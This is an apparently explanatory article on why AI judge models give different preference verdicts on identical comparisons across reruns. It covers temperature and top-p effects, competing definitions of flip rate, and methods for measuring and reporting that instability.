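# Run-to-run changes in AI preference verdicts on identical comparisons

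## What is an AI preference verdict, and what counts as asking the same question again?

An AI preference verdict is a language model's judgment of which of two responses is better. The model, called the judge, receives a prompt, two responses to that prompt, and an instruction that defines "better". It chooses the first response, the second response or, if the instruction allows it, a tie.

The judge's instruction can run from a sentence or two to several paragraphs. Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022), in *Constitutional AI*, wrote sixteen short principles, one of which begins "Which of these assistant responses is less harmful?" A longer example is the default judge prompt for Arena-Hard, a benchmark of 500 difficult user prompts, which Yorke (2026) reprints in *Behind Aggregate Scores*. The judge must first write its own answer, then compare both responses with it, correct mistakes, and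 weigh helpfulness, relevance and concision. It must finish with one of five labels, from "A is significantly better" through a tie to "B is significantly better".

Developers use these verdicts as training data, and a judge used this way is called a labeler. Bai and colleagues at Anthropic had a labeler compare 182,831 pairs of responses for harmlessness and added 135,296 human comparisons for helpfulness. They trained a preference model, which scores single responses, on both sets, then used its scores as the reward when training the final assistant with reinforcement learning.

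Benchmarks are the other large use of preference verdicts. AlpacaEval compares a candidate model's responses to 805 instructions with those of a fixed reference model and scores the candidate by its win rate. According to *JudgeArena* (2026), AlpacaEval's judge gives its preference as a single letter, while Arena-Hard's judge writes its own reference answer before it picks a label. A benchmark score averages hundreds of verdicts, so changes in opposite directions can cancel out. The averaging doesn't help with individual preference labels or with a safety review that flags one response. Yorke makes the same distinction, arguing that a judge can be steady enough to rank two models but too unsteady to label single prompts.

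### One judge call, step by step

In an invented example, a user writes, "My father takes warfarin and has a headache. Can he take ibuprofen?" Warfarin slows blood clotting, and adding ibuprofen raises the risk of bleeding. Response A explains this, advises against ibuprofen and suggests paracetamol at the usual dose. Response B also advises against ibuprofen but names no alternative. Instead, it tells the user to ring a pharmacist and adds that a sudden, severe headache in someone on warfarin needs emergency care. The principle for comparing them is the sentence above about which response is less harmful. Neither response is dangerous, and sensible people could choose either, since A offers a way to treat the headache and B covers a possible emergency.

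The software that runs the judge first assembles a single text. In the format used by Bai and colleagues, it contains the conversation, the principle, the two responses labeled A and B, and then the words "The answer is:". The software splits this text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words. The model processes them and gives every token in its vocabulary a logit, a raw score for how well that token would continue the text. Suppose the letter A gets a logit of 2.0, the letter B gets 1.6, the word "Both" gets −2.0, and every other token scores too low to matter.

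A function named softmax turns these scores into probabilities. For a token i with logit zᵢ, at temperature T:

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / T)

The sum in the denominator runs over all tokens, so the probabilities add up to 1. At a temperature of 1, the warfarin comparison gives about 59% for A, 40% for B and 1% for "Both". Temperature divides the logits before the exponential, so a temperature below 1 widens the gaps between them. At 0.2, the same three logits give 88% for A and 12% for B. Because division by zero is undefined, serving software handles a temperature of zero by always taking the highest-scoring token. This is called greedy decoding, and on these logits it returns A.

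At temperatures above zero, the software draws a token at random according to the probabilities, and two filters can limit which tokens it draws from. Top-k keeps only the k highest-scoring tokens. Top-p keeps the smallest group of leading tokens whose probabilities add up to at least p. With top-p at 0.9, "Both" is excluded, and A and B have probabilities of roughly 60% and 40%. With top-k at 1, only A is left, so the software must pick it.

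A deterministic procedure makes the random draw, starting from a number called the seed. Given the same seed and exactly the same probabilities, it picks the same token again. If the draw gives A, a program reads the letter and records "first response", and the call ends.

This call was as short as a judge call can be, since a single token decided it. Many judges write a rationale first, as Arena-Hard's must. Each token of the rationale joins the input for the next one, so the logits of A and B at the end depend on every word before them, and a call with a few hundred tokens of rationale contains a few hundred draws. The program also has to find the verdict in the text. Yorke's parser searches for the labels and takes the last one, which means that a judge that mentions several labels while it deliberates gets credit only for its final choice. An output with no label counts as missing. (Bai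 and colleagues' basic labeler needed no draw at all, because they read off the probabilities of the two letters.)

### What has to stay the same

In *The Coin Flip Judge?*, Yagubyan (2026) formally defines a judge trial as taking a question, two responses, an instruction template and settings such as the model, the temperature and the order of the responses, and returning A, B or a tie. Yagubyan treats the trial as stochastic, so the same input can produce different outputs, and defines consistency as the stability of those outputs over repeated trials with every part of the input fixed.

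Two judge calls make an identical comparison when they use the same prompt, instructions, model version and decoding settings, and present the same two responses in the same order. A run is one complete pass of the judge over a set of comparisons, and a rerun is a second pass over identical comparisons.

"Instructions" covers all the text around the responses, including any worked examples and the wording that asks for a particular verdict format. "Decoding settings" covers more than temperature. *Second-Order Response Laws for LLM Judges* (2026) reports these settings in unusual detail. For its two open-weight judges, it gives the temperatures, top-p at 1, top-k off, a cap of 512 output tokens, reasoning mode off, the number format and the type of graphics processor.

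The cap on a judge's output length can determine whether a verdict exists. In a pilot for *Pinned and Still Unstable* (Ayyagari, 2026), about 24% of the verdicts from Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro could not be read because the judge ran past its 4,096-token limit before reaching a verdict. Ayyagari attributes this to repetitive, runaway text, which the pilot's very small reasoning budget had encouraged. A rerun with a different cap or reasoning budget would change which comparisons have a verdict.

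Two comparisons can count as identical even if they use different random seeds. Fixing the seed makes a rerun repeat the same random draws, which helps with debugging but doesn't show how often a sampled verdict would change. Studies of sampled verdicts therefore let the seed vary and hold everything else fixed. *Second-Order Response Laws for LLM Judges* does this and records each seed.

The judge also has to compute its answer again. Some services store answers to recent requests, and getting a stored answer back is no evidence of stability. Ayyagari did not prevent such caching. Every judge in the study changed at least a few verdicts, so the service cannot have returned stored answers every time. But occasional stored answers would have hidden some changes, so Ayyagari presents the measured rates as lower bounds.

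Users cannot always control the sampling settings. According to OpenRouter's *Claude 4.7 Migration Guide*, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 ignores temperature, top-p and top-k. A researcher can still send that model identical comparisons, but cannot set it to use greedy decoding.

### Four changes that are easy to mistake for a rerun

**Swapping the answer order.** Putting Response B of the warfarin comparison first changes the judge's input, even though a human reader would call it the same question. Benchmarks swap the order to cancel any bias towards one position. In *Rubric Judgments Lack Uncertainty* (2026), for instance, the judge is called twice on every Arena-Hard prompt at temperature zero, once in each order, so neither call is a rerun of the other.

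A judge can give highly repeatable verdicts and still be sensitive to the order of the answers. *Reliability without Validity* (2026) measured both properties for fourteen judges. On the benchmark MT-Bench, the small open model Qwen 3 8B had the most repeatable verdicts, with an agreement coefficient of 0.992 between reruns, where 1 is perfect agreement. It also changed the most verdicts when the order was swapped, 18.9%. The least repeatable judge, Kimi K2.5, had a coefficient of 0.917 and changed only 9.5%.

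Yagubyan's own experiment runs into this problem. The definition lists response order among the things to hold fixed, yet the fifty trials per question shuffle the order at random. The resulting flip rates mix reruns with swaps, and the mixture may matter, since one of the two judges, GPT-4o-mini, gave its majority to the first-placed response on 21 of 29 questions. (Yagubyan grants that a taste for text from its own model family could explain part of that.)

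**Rewording the instruction.** Yagubyan also wrote two judge prompts with the same meaning and ran both on ten questions with two judges. The majority verdict differed between the prompts in 5 of the 20 cases. Bai and colleagues deliberately varied the instruction further by drawing one of their sixteen principles at random for each comparison, so a second labeling pass with new draws would use a different principle for most pairs.

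A raw count of changes after a rewording overstates what the rewording did, because some of those verdicts would have changed anyway. Yorke measured this directly, with OpenAI's GPT-4.1 as the judge at temperature zero. Replacing Arena-Hard's criteria with ones that put accuracy first changed the outcome on 26.9% of prompts. Rerunning the original criteria, with nothing altered, changed 21.2%, and rerunning the new ones changed 19.3%. Yorke subtracts the average of the two rerun rates, which leaves 6.7 percentage points for the change of criteria. About three quarters of the apparent effect was ordinary rerun variation. (Each of Yorke's outcomes combines two calls, one per answer order, so a rerun there repeats both.)

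**Changing the model version.** Providers update models, and a general name such as "gpt-4.1" can point to different versions at different times. Researchers guard against this by pinning the judge, or fixing it to one version. Yorke's first repeat, in August 2026, used the same unpinned name as the original run in May, so a model update may account for some of the 20.0% of winners that changed. The October runs used a dated version name. Ayyagari used Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 4.6, neighbouring versions of one Anthropic model, to judge the same ten candidate models on Arena-Hard. The two judges ranked about 5 of the 45 pairs of candidates in opposite order.

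Pinning a model version does not fix the infrastructure that runs it. OpenAI's *Reproducible outputs with the seed parameter* explains that each response carries a "system fingerprint", a code for the serving configuration. This code may change a few times a year when the company updates its infrastructure. A researcher who sends the same request to the same version is still asking the same question, so the effects of such updates belong with the nondeterminism described below.

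**Regenerating the responses.** Rerunning a whole benchmark often means having the candidate models write their responses again. Response A might then leave out the paracetamol, and a different verdict would be justified. Ayyagari generated each candidate response once, stored it, and gave every run the same text, so any change had to come from the judge. Ordinary benchmark reruns combine the judge's variation with variation in the responses.

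### Two sources of change

With all of this fixed, a verdict can still change for two reasons. One is deliberate sampling. At a temperature of 1, the default on Anthropic's interface, the model should choose B in the warfarin comparison about four times in ten, even when it is working correctly.

The other is inference nondeterminism: the serving system can compute slightly different logits for the same request because of how it does the arithmetic. Google Cloud's *Content generation parameters* describes output at temperature zero as mostly deterministic, with a small amount of variation still possible, and Anthropic warns that even 0.0 will not be fully deterministic. Fixing the seed does not guarantee identical outputs either. OpenAI's *Advanced usage* guide promises only "(mostly) deterministic outputs" to users who set one, and Microsoft's *Reproducible output* page calls it "not uncommon"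 for responses to vary even when the seed and fingerprint both match.

Above temperature zero, the two sources act together, so a count of changed verdicts cannot show how much each contributed. Greedy decoding removes the first source, sampling. With the logits above, it should return Response A in every run, so any verdict for B would have to come from the arithmetic.

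## How is a change of verdict counted?

Papers on AI judges often report instability as a "flip rate", but they don't all define it the same way. Yagubyan uses the term for the share of repeated verdicts that differ from the most common one. Ayyagari uses it for the probability that two runs disagree. In *Reliability without Validity*, the "flip rate" column gives the share of verdicts that change when the two responses swap places, so it doesn't describe reruns. The same verdicts can give a figure two or three times as high under one definition as under another.

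### Four measures from the same verdicts

Suppose a researcher sends the warfarin comparison to the judge ten times at temperature 1. The judge chooses Response A seven times and Response B three times.

The minority share is the fraction of verdicts that differ from the most common one. With R runs, and with n standing for the number of times each verdict occurred, it is

minority share = 1 − max(n_A, n_B, n_tie) / R

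Here that gives 1 − 7/10, or 30%. This estimates how often a single call will differ from the verdict that most calls in a long series would give.

The disagreement rate compares runs with each other. Ten runs make 10 × 9 / 2 = 45 different pairs. A pair disagrees if it joins one of the seven verdicts for A to one of the three for B, and there are 7 × 3 = 21 such pairs. The disagreement rate is therefore 21/45, or 47%. For any two-way split in which one response wins a of the R runs, the formula is

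disagreement rate = a(R − a) / C(R, 2)

where C(R, 2) is the number of pairs. If the judge also returned ties, the numerator becomes n_A·n_B + n_A·n_tie + n_B·n_tie. This rate estimates how often a second run would contradict the first. It exceeds the minority share here because a pair can disagree in two ways: either run may be the one that departs from the usual verdict.

The waver fraction is the share of a benchmark's comparisons whose verdict changed at least once across repeated runs, regardless of how evenly the verdicts split. The warfarin comparison changed during its ten runs, so it counts once as wavering, and it would count the same with a 9–1 split as with a 5–5 split.

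Ayyagari's fourth measure, conditional intensity, is the average disagreement rate among the wavering comparisons only. Multiplying it by the waver fraction gives the mean disagreement rate over all comparisons. On Arena-Hard, for example, 12.5% of Gemini 2.5 Pro's comparisons wavered, with an intensity of 39.6%, so its mean disagreement rate was 4.9%.

The table applies all four to an invented benchmark of 100 comparisons, each judged ten times. The judge gives the same verdict all ten times on 80 of them and splits 7–3 on the other 20.

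| Measure | Value | What it estimates |
|---|---|---|
| Mean minority share | 6% | How often one call departs from the judge's usual verdict |
| Mean disagreement rate | 9.3% | How often two runs differ on the same comparison |
| Waver fraction | 20% | How many comparisons changed at all in ten runs |
| Conditional intensity | 47% | How often two runs differ on a comparison that wavered |

The minority share is most useful to a developer who plans to store one verdict per comparison as a training label. The disagreement rate is the measure for someone who wants to know whether a second pass over a benchmark would reproduce the first. The waver fraction is useful for finding comparisons that deserve a closer look, provided the reader knows how many runs it is based on.

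Some studies instead report a chance-corrected coefficient, such as Cohen's kappa or Krippendorff's alpha, because raw agreement can look high when one verdict dominates. Haldar and Hockenmaier (2025) point out in *Rating Roulette* that if two raters each give the same label to 95% of items, they would agree on 90.5% of items by chance alone.

### Why average rates do not convert

For a single comparison with two possible verdicts, the probability that two fresh runs disagree can be calculated from the long-run minority share, m, which is the probability that any one call returns the less common verdict. The runs disagree when exactly one of them returns that verdict, which has probability 2m(1 − m). When m is 30%, the probability of disagreement is 42%.

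The ten runs above also had a minority share of 30%, but their disagreement rate was 47%, not 42%. The formula 2m(1 − m) gives the chance that two new draws disagree, whereas the count over run pairs never pairs a run with itself. This raises the figure by a factor of R/(R − 1), here 10/9, and makes the pair count correct on average. A judge with a long-run minority share of 30% may split ten runs 7–3, 8–2, 6–4 or, occasionally, 10–0, but over many sets of ten runs the disagreement rate averages 42%.

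The formula 2m(1 − m) can overestimate the disagreement rate when m is an average over many comparisons. Suppose half the comparisons have a long-run minority share of 30% and the other half have 0%. The first half have a disagreement rate of 42% and the second half 0%, so the mean rate is 21%. Putting the mean minority share of 15% into the formula gives 25.5%.

The error grows when instability is spread less evenly across comparisons. If 30% of comparisons are coin flips and the rest never change, the mean minority share is again 15%, but the mean disagreement rate is only 15%. With two possible verdicts, a mean minority share of 15% is compatible with any mean disagreement rate from 15% to 25.5%, and the rate reaches 25.5% only if every comparison is equally unstable. The mean disagreement rate is never below the mean minority share, even when ties are allowed, because the chance that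 a second run repeats the first cannot exceed the probability of the most common verdict.

Yagubyan reports a mean minority share of 13.6% and concludes that "roughly one in seven evaluations would change if re-run". That conclusion is about the disagreement rate, which is at least one in seven for this minority share but could be as high as about 24%. The paper's "noise budget" also treats the two measures as the same. Yagubyan defines it as the number of outcomes that would change on a rerun but calculates it from the minority share. The 13.6% is the chance that a single verdict differs from the majority of fifty.

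The conversions are tighter with very few runs, because the verdicts can split in only a few ways. Haldar and Hockenmaier had three open-weight judges repeat their verdicts three times on conversations from MT-Bench, with ties allowed. The most consistent judge, Qwen 3, gave the same verdict in all three runs on 61.3% of cases, so its waver fraction was 38.7%. A comparison that wavers in three runs must split 2–1 or, if a tie is one of the verdicts, 1–1–1. At least two of the three run pairs then disagree, and at least one of the three verdicts is in the minority, so the mean disagreement rate was at least 25.8% and the mean minority share at least 12.9%. Depending on the measure, a paper could correctly report this judge's flip rate as 39%, 26% or 13%.

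### What the number of runs does to each measure

Two studies that use the same definition may still not be comparable, because some measures depend on how many times the judge evaluated each comparison. The table shows what to expect from a judge whose underlying behaviour never changes.

| Runs | Chance of wavering, if the long-run minority share is 5% | Average minority share of an evenly split comparison | Average disagreement rate of an evenly split comparison |
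|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10% | 25% | 50% |
| 3 | 14% | 25% | 50% |
| 5 | 23% | 31% | 50% |
| 10 | 40% | 38% | 50% |
| 50 | 92% | 44% | 50% |

The waver fraction, the share of comparisons whose verdict changed at least once, can rise but not fall as runs are added. If a judge departs from its usual verdict on a comparison in one call out of twenty, that comparison will probably look stable after five runs and very likely look unstable after fifty. The fraction therefore means little without the number of runs.

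The minority share has a subtler bias. If the judge is indifferent between two responses, its long-run minority share is 50%. But ten verdicts seldom split exactly 5–5, and whichever response is ahead counts as the majority, so the minority share averages about 38% over ten runs and only 44% over fifty. The bias is largest for evenly split comparisons and almost disappears for lopsided ones. When the long-run minority share is 30%, the average over ten runs is 29%.

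Yagubyan's temperature experiment has this problem because it compares fifty trials at temperature 1 with ten at temperature 0. Even if the judges were equally unstable at both settings, the shorter series would show a lower minority share. For two-way verdicts, this could produce a relative fall of about 15% at most. Yagubyan reports falls of 43% and 79%, so the unequal run counts exaggerate the effect of temperature but can't explain all of it.

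Conditional intensity moves in the opposite direction from the waver fraction. With two runs it is always 100%, because the only way to waver is to disagree on the single available pair. Ayyagari works out a reference value for larger numbers of runs. If every split from 1–9 to 9–1 were equally common among the wavering comparisons, the intensity over R runs would average

(R + 1) / (3(R − 1))

which is 50% for five runs, 40.7% for ten and 36.8% for twenty. If instead every wavering comparison had a single dissenting run out of ten, the intensity would be 20%. An intensity near 40% in a ten-run study, which is roughly what Ayyagari measured, is thus a sign of many fairly even splits. The same 40% in a five-run study would indicate more lopsided ones.

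The expected disagreement rate is the same for two runs as for fifty, so it is the best choice for comparing studies with different numbers of runs. Additional runs still reduce its random error. With two runs, each comparison contributes either 0% or 100%, so the estimate is useful only when averaged over many comparisons. Agreement coefficients computed over run pairs have a similar advantage. When Haldar and Hockenmaier tried up to ten runs, their alpha values did not change significantly, and they settled on three.

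### Choices that raise or lower the count

Once the number of runs and the definition are settled, the researcher still has to decide whether a move into or out of a tie counts as a change of verdict. Ayyagari counts every change equally, so a move from "B" to a tie weighs as much as a move from "B" to "A". A researcher interested only in reversals would ignore the first kind. The choice can change the result by a factor of ten. Yorke's rerun rate of 21.2% includes every change of outcome, but the judge switched from one model's win to the other's on only 2.0% of prompts. Nearly all the changes were moves into or out of a tie.

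Yorke averages the verdicts from the two answer orders on a five-point scale to get each outcome. If the judge calls a tie in one order and slightly prefers a model in the other, the average is half a point, which Yorke counts as a win. Treating half a point as a tie lowers the rerun rate from 21.2% to 19.3%. An outcome built from two calls also has two chances to change, so its rate of change isn't directly comparable with the rate for single calls.

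Counting ties as a third verdict also raises the maximum long-run values of both the minority share and the disagreement rate from 50% to two thirds. Yagubyan describes one question, with a minority share of 56%, as worse than a fair 50/50 split, but the share could exceed 50% only because ties counted as a third outcome. A judge choosing at random among three verdicts would average a minority share of about 60% over fifty trials.

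Mixing answer orders across runs can make a consistent judge look unstable. Suppose a judge always chooses whichever response comes first, and a researcher runs the comparison fifty times, with Response A first in half of the runs. The wins split 25–25, giving a minority share of 50% and a disagreement rate of 51%, even though every identical comparison returned an identical verdict. The researcher can avoid this by pairing only runs that used the same order, then averaging the two orders' rates. Ayyagari's main experiment always put the reference answer first, which isolates rerun variation but measures it in only one order. In a pilot with the order reversed, one judge's rate barely changed (2.86% against 2.89%) and another's went from 6.2% to 7.6%.

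The measured disagreement rate depends on how unreadable outputs are counted. If ten runs give five verdicts for A, two for B and three that the program can't read, dropping the unreadable ones leaves a 5–2 split and a disagreement rate of 10/21, or 48%. Treating "no verdict" as a separate outcome raises the rate to 31/45, or 69%. Ayyagari dropped them and divided by the remaining pairs, excluding any comparison with fewer than two readable verdicts. This is reasonable if failures occur at random, but if the judge exceeds its length limit mostly on close comparisons, it removes the cases most likely to change. Ayyagari found no such concentration in the pilot. In the main experiment, the judge had to fill in a fixed verdict field, and at least 99.8% of verdicts were readable.

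Reruns can miss changes of verdict when the service returns stored answers. If the second of two runs receives a stored copy of the first verdict 30% of the time, the measured disagreement rate will be 30% lower than the true rate, so 42% would appear as 29%. One judge could also look steadier than another because more of its answers were stored. Ayyagari raises this possibility for Claude Haiku 4.5, whose verdicts hardly ever changed. *Reliability without Validity* disabled response caching for its reruns. If a service does not allow this, a researcher can add a short meaningless string to each prompt, but Ayyagari notes that this slightly changes the input, so the result also reflects a little prompt sensitivity.

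Regenerating the responses for each rerun adds the candidate models' variation to the judge's, so the resulting rate should have a different name from the rate measured on stored responses. Stored responses, however, keep any defects they have. In Ayyagari's experiment, a 2,048-token limit cut off about 13% of the Arena-Hard answers. The reruns are still valid because every run used the same truncated text, but the rate might differ on complete answers.

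### How certain is a measured rate?

Repeated verdicts on one comparison are not independent evidence about the average comparison, so a confidence interval that treats each pair of runs as a separate observation will be too narrow. A study with 500 comparisons and ten runs of each has 22,500 run pairs, but if those 500 comparisons happen to include unusually many close calls, more runs won't correct for it.

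The usual solution is a bootstrap that resamples whole comparisons. The program draws 500 comparisons at random from the original 500, allowing repeats, takes all the runs for each, and recalculates the rate. After thousands of repetitions, the middle 95% of the results form the interval. Yorke did this with 20,000 repetitions and obtained 18.4% to 24.1% around the 21.2% rate, from three runs on nearly 500 prompts. Treating the three run pairs on each prompt as independent would have given about 19% to 23%.

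If the same prompt appears in several comparisons, the prompt is the safer unit to resample. Ayyagari's 5,000 Arena-Hard comparisons came from 500 prompts and ten candidate models, so each prompt and each reference answer occurred ten times. For a separate question, whether neighbouring models on a leaderboard can be distinguished, Ayyagari resampled prompts and then drew one run for each, to imitate a benchmark that calls its judge once. An earlier version averaged all ten runs instead, which made the judge's variation look about ten times smaller than it would be in such a benchmark.

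Individual comparisons are much harder to be certain about, even after five identical verdicts. Ayyagari calculates that if a response wins none of five runs, a 95% interval for its chance of winning still extends from 0 to about 45%. If the less common verdict occurs 30% of the time in the long run, five runs will all give the same verdict about 17% of the time.

### A checklist for repeat experiments

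1. Decide on the measure and the treatment of ties before looking at the verdicts. Report the number of runs beside every rate.
2. Store each candidate response once, check it for truncation, and send exactly the same text in every run.
3. Repeat every judge setup separately. Across Yorke's eight versions of the judge instructions, unchanged reruns altered between 2.0% and 21.2% of outcomes, so the rate for one setup is a poor guide to another.
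4. Use at least two runs to estimate a mean disagreement rate over several hundred comparisons, and more to identify which comparisons are unstable. Ayyagari recommends at least five for any published leaderboard entry.
5. Keep the answer order fixed within each set of repeats. If both orders matter, give each its own set.
6. Disable response caching, and record the model version, the temperature, the output limit and any reasoning budget.
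7. Set a limit on unreadable outputs in advance. Ayyagari's software stopped the experiment if more than 1% of a rerun's verdicts failed to parse.
8. Spread the runs over several days if the rate is meant to describe the service in general. Yorke completed all the October runs in one day and cautions that the rate may vary between days.
9. Resample whole comparisons, or whole prompts where they recur, when calculating intervals.
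10. Publish the verdict from every run on every comparison. With these, a reader can calculate any of the four measures, including the ones the original paper left out.

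## How does sampling temperature change how often verdicts flip?

The effect of temperature is easiest to work out for a judge whose first output token is the verdict. Two logits then settle the matter, one for A and one for B, and only the gap between them counts. If D is the logit of A minus the logit of B, the softmax formula reduces to

P(A) = 1 / (1 + exp(−D / T))

Two runs disagree with probability 2p(1 − p), where p is P(A). With a gap of 1, the judge chooses A 73% of the time at a temperature of 1, so two runs disagree 39% of the time. At 0.5, it chooses A 88% of the time and the disagreement rate drops to 21%. At 0.2, it chooses A 99.3% of the time and the disagreement rate is 1.3%.

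The table gives the disagreement rate for four gaps. The second row, 0.4, is the gap in the warfarin comparison.

| Logit gap | T = 1 | T = 0.5 | T = 0.2 | T = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 50% | 50% | 47% | 39% |
| 0.4 | 48% | 43% | 21% | 3.5% |
| 1 | 39% | 21% | 1.3% | 0.01% |
| 3 | 9% | 0.5% | under 0.01% | under 0.01% |

D and T appear in the formula only as a ratio, so halving the temperature has the same effect as doubling the gap. Temperature also can't change which verdict is more likely. Li, Sleem and colleagues (2026) point out in *The Necessity of Setting Temperature in LLM-as-a-Judge* that it rescales the logits without changing their order. A single-token judge that usually answers A at a temperature of 1 will therefore also answer A under greedy decoding.

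Averaged over a benchmark, the disagreement rate falls more slowly than most rows of the table suggest. Suppose the gaps in a set of comparisons are spread evenly between 0 and 5. The mean disagreement rate is then about 20% at a temperature of 1, 10% at 0.5 and 4% at 0.2, roughly in proportion to the temperature. Lowering the temperature quickly stabilizes verdicts on comparisons with wide gaps but barely affects near-ties. At a temperature of 1, any comparison with a gap under 2.9 has a disagreement rate above 10%, while at 0.2 only those with a gap under about 0.6 do.

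Raising the temperature pushes the flip rate towards its ceiling, which is 50% with two possible verdicts and two thirds if the judge can also declare a tie. Ayyagari warns against calling a comparison a tie when its flip rate exceeds 50%, because with two possible verdicts even a perfectly indifferent judge would exceed 50% only by chance.

### What top-k and top-p do to a two-way choice

Top-k has little to do here. At k = 2 or more it removes only stray tokens such as "Both".

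Lowering top-p can cut the disagreement rate abruptly to zero. In the comparison with a gap of 1 at a temperature of 1, A has 73% of the probability. With top-p at 0.9, A alone falls short of the threshold, so B remains possible and two runs disagree 39% of the time. With top-p at 0.7, A alone meets the threshold, so the software discards B and the runs never disagree. Any top-p of 0.5 or lower makes every two-way choice greedy.

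At the common top-p setting of 0.95, the less likely verdict is never sampled once the gap between the two verdicts exceeds 2.9 times the temperature. Closer comparisons are unaffected. If gaps are evenly spread, this setting lowers the mean disagreement rate by about a tenth, and a top-p of 0.9 lowers it by about a fifth. These figures assume the software applies the temperature before the top-p filter. If it filters first, the cutoff stays at the same gap whatever the temperature.

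### When the judge writes a rationale first

If a judge explains itself before deciding, temperature affects every token it writes, and the probability of A becomes an average over all the rationales it might write:

P(A) = Σᵣ P_T(r) × 1 / (1 + exp(−Dᵣ / T))

Here r is one possible rationale, P_T(r) is the chance of writing it at temperature T, and Dᵣ is the gap between the verdict logits after that rationale. Each rationale might almost fully determine the verdict that follows it, and the verdict could still change between runs. If 70% of the judge's rationales end with a gap of 5 in favour of A and the other 30% with a gap of 5 in favour of B, two runs disagree 42% of the time.

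Lowering the temperature is also no longer guaranteed to reduce flips. Suppose a judge of the warfarin comparison opens its rationale in one of two ways at a temperature of 1. It opens with pain relief 55% of the time, and in 60% of those cases it chooses A, which suggests paracetamol. It opens with the emergency warning 45% of the time, and in only 10% of those cases it chooses A. Overall, it chooses A 37.5% of the time. The next table compares this judge with one that gives its verdict directly and also chooses A 37.5% of the time at a temperature of 1. For simplicity, we assume that temperature affects only the opening and the verdict.

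| Temperature | Disagreement, direct verdict | Disagreement, rationale first | Usual verdict, rationale first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 47% | 47% | B |
| 0.5 | 39% | 49% | B |
| 0.2 | 13% | 46% | A |
| 0.1 | 1% | 23% | A |
| 0 (greedy) | 0% | 0% | A |

Lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.5 makes the second judge slightly less repeatable. At temperature 0, its usual verdict changes from B to A, because greedy decoding always picks the more likely opening and never produces the other, which strongly favors B. The direct judge prefers B at every temperature.

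Li and colleagues tested both formats on open-weight judges, asking for either the verdict alone or a brief explanation followed by the verdict. They ran 350 comparisons from MT-Bench ten times each, with different seeds and top-p at 0.95. Their consistency score is the share of pairs of consecutive runs that agree, so subtracting it from 100% gives a disagreement rate.

| Judge | Output | T = 0.01 | T = 1 | T = 3 |
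|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Next 80B | Verdict only | 2% | 4% | 16% |
| Qwen3-Next 80B | Explanation first | 6% | 10% | 34% |
| Gemma 3 27B | Verdict only | 0% | 1% | 7% |
| Gemma 3 27B | Explanation first | 1% | 4% | 14% |

The explanation at least doubled the rate in every pairing. On a second set of 150 harder questions from MMLU-Pro, it raised the rate at every temperature, though by less in some cases. Li and colleagues suggest this is because longer output gives temperature more tokens to act on.

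Sampling can hardly explain why 6% of Qwen's run pairs disagreed at temperature 0.01, where a token whose logit trails the top one by only 0.1 has about a 1 in 22,000 chance of being picked. Either some competing tokens in the explanations had almost exactly equal logits, or the logits shifted between runs.

At a temperature of 3, the rates for Qwen with an explanation are hard to trust because 37% of its MT-Bench outputs and 46% of its MMLU-Pro outputs were unreadable, and the formula for consistency has no term for such outputs. Unreadable outputs may also explain why another judge, Llama 3.1 8B, became *more* consistent as the temperature rose. Li and colleagues think a model this small is close to guessing at random, but random guessing should give low consistency at every temperature. Llama's consistency rose along with its rate of unreadable outputs, which is what would happen if two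 unreadable outputs counted as agreeing.

The same experiments suggest that higher temperatures reduce repeatability much more than accuracy. Li and colleagues estimate that setting the temperature at 1.5 or above lowers consistency by 10 to 17 percentage points, depending on the setup, but agreement with the reference labels by only 1 to 3 points.

### Yagubyan's comparison of temperature 1 with temperature 0

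The most detailed data on hosted judges come from Yagubyan, who sought out closely matched responses. Each of the 29 pairs has one response from GPT-4o-mini and one from GPT-4o, and when the judges scored the responses separately, the two sides averaged 9.3 and 9.4 out of 10. Two OpenAI judges, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-mini, compared every pair fifty times at the default temperature of 1. Yagubyan then repeated the comparisons ten times at temperature zero.

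| | GPT-4o-mini | GPT-4.1-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Mean minority share, T = 1 | 13.3% | 13.9% |
| 95% interval, T = 1 | 7.7% to 19.4% | 7.7% to 20.3% |
| Median minority share, T = 1 | 4% | 6% |
| Highest minority share, T = 1 | 46% | 56% |
| Mean minority share, T = 0 | 2.8% | 7.9% |

The means and medians differ because the instability was uneven across questions. For each judge, four of the 29 questions account for nearly half of the total. The paper's summary counts 8 questions on which GPT-4o-mini's verdict never changed and 10 for GPT-4.1-mini, but the question-by-question list in its appendix has 11 and 14. The means and medians match the list, so the error seems confined to the summary's counts of these questions.

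The list also gives a better estimate of the disagreement rate than the means do. Calculated question by question, the rate is at least 18% for both judges. The 56% question is a reasoning task on which GPT-4.1-mini's most common verdict was a tie, with 22 of the 50 votes. However the other 28 votes were split between A and B, two runs on that question would disagree between 61% and 66% of the time.

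These rates are far above the 1% and 4% that Li and colleagues found for verdict-only judges at the same temperature. Part of the difference must come from the material, since their MT-Bench pairs come from models as far apart as GPT-3.5 and Llama 13B, so the quality gaps are presumably wider. The shuffled answer order may also contribute, because it can make a position-biased judge look unstable.

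Greedy decoding would not remove the effect of shuffling, so the results at temperature zero limit how much of the instability order alone could have caused. This assumes that Yagubyan kept shuffling at temperature zero, as the description of that experiment as a repeat implies. GPT-4o-mini's rate there was only 2.8%, or 8 dissenting verdicts out of 290, so most of its 13.3% at a temperature of 1 must have depended on sampling.

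GPT-4.1-mini's result is harder to interpret. Its 7.9% comes from 23 dissenting verdicts, all on seven questions, or about 3.3 in every ten verdicts on those questions. A judge that chose by position alone would average about 3.8 on the same questions. Yagubyan attributes the remaining changes to the service's arithmetic, but a stable preference for one position could explain most of them. Repeating the seven questions with the order fixed would distinguish between these explanations.

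This is harder to work out because the paper uses "A" in one place for whichever response came first and in another for GPT-4o-mini's response. If the software recorded positions, the recorded verdicts of a judge that reliably preferred the same text would have split about 50–50 when the order was shuffled, and a question with no verdict changes would be one where the judge always chose the same position.

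The shorter series at zero is a smaller worry, since it can explain only part of either judge's fall.

Yagubyan's main prompt asks for exactly one label, so the single-token formula should roughly apply and can convert each question's minority share into a logit gap. A share of 22% corresponds to a gap of about 1.3, and a share of 46% to a gap of 0.16. If GPT-4o-mini's gaps stay the same at other temperatures, its mean minority share would be about 8% at 0.5 and 4% at 0.2. Nearly all of the 4% would come from the four questions with measured shares of 44% or 46%. These predictions ignore ties and the shuffling, and Yagubyan didn't run either temperature, but they would be easy to check.

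### Judges that run at the default, by accident or by design

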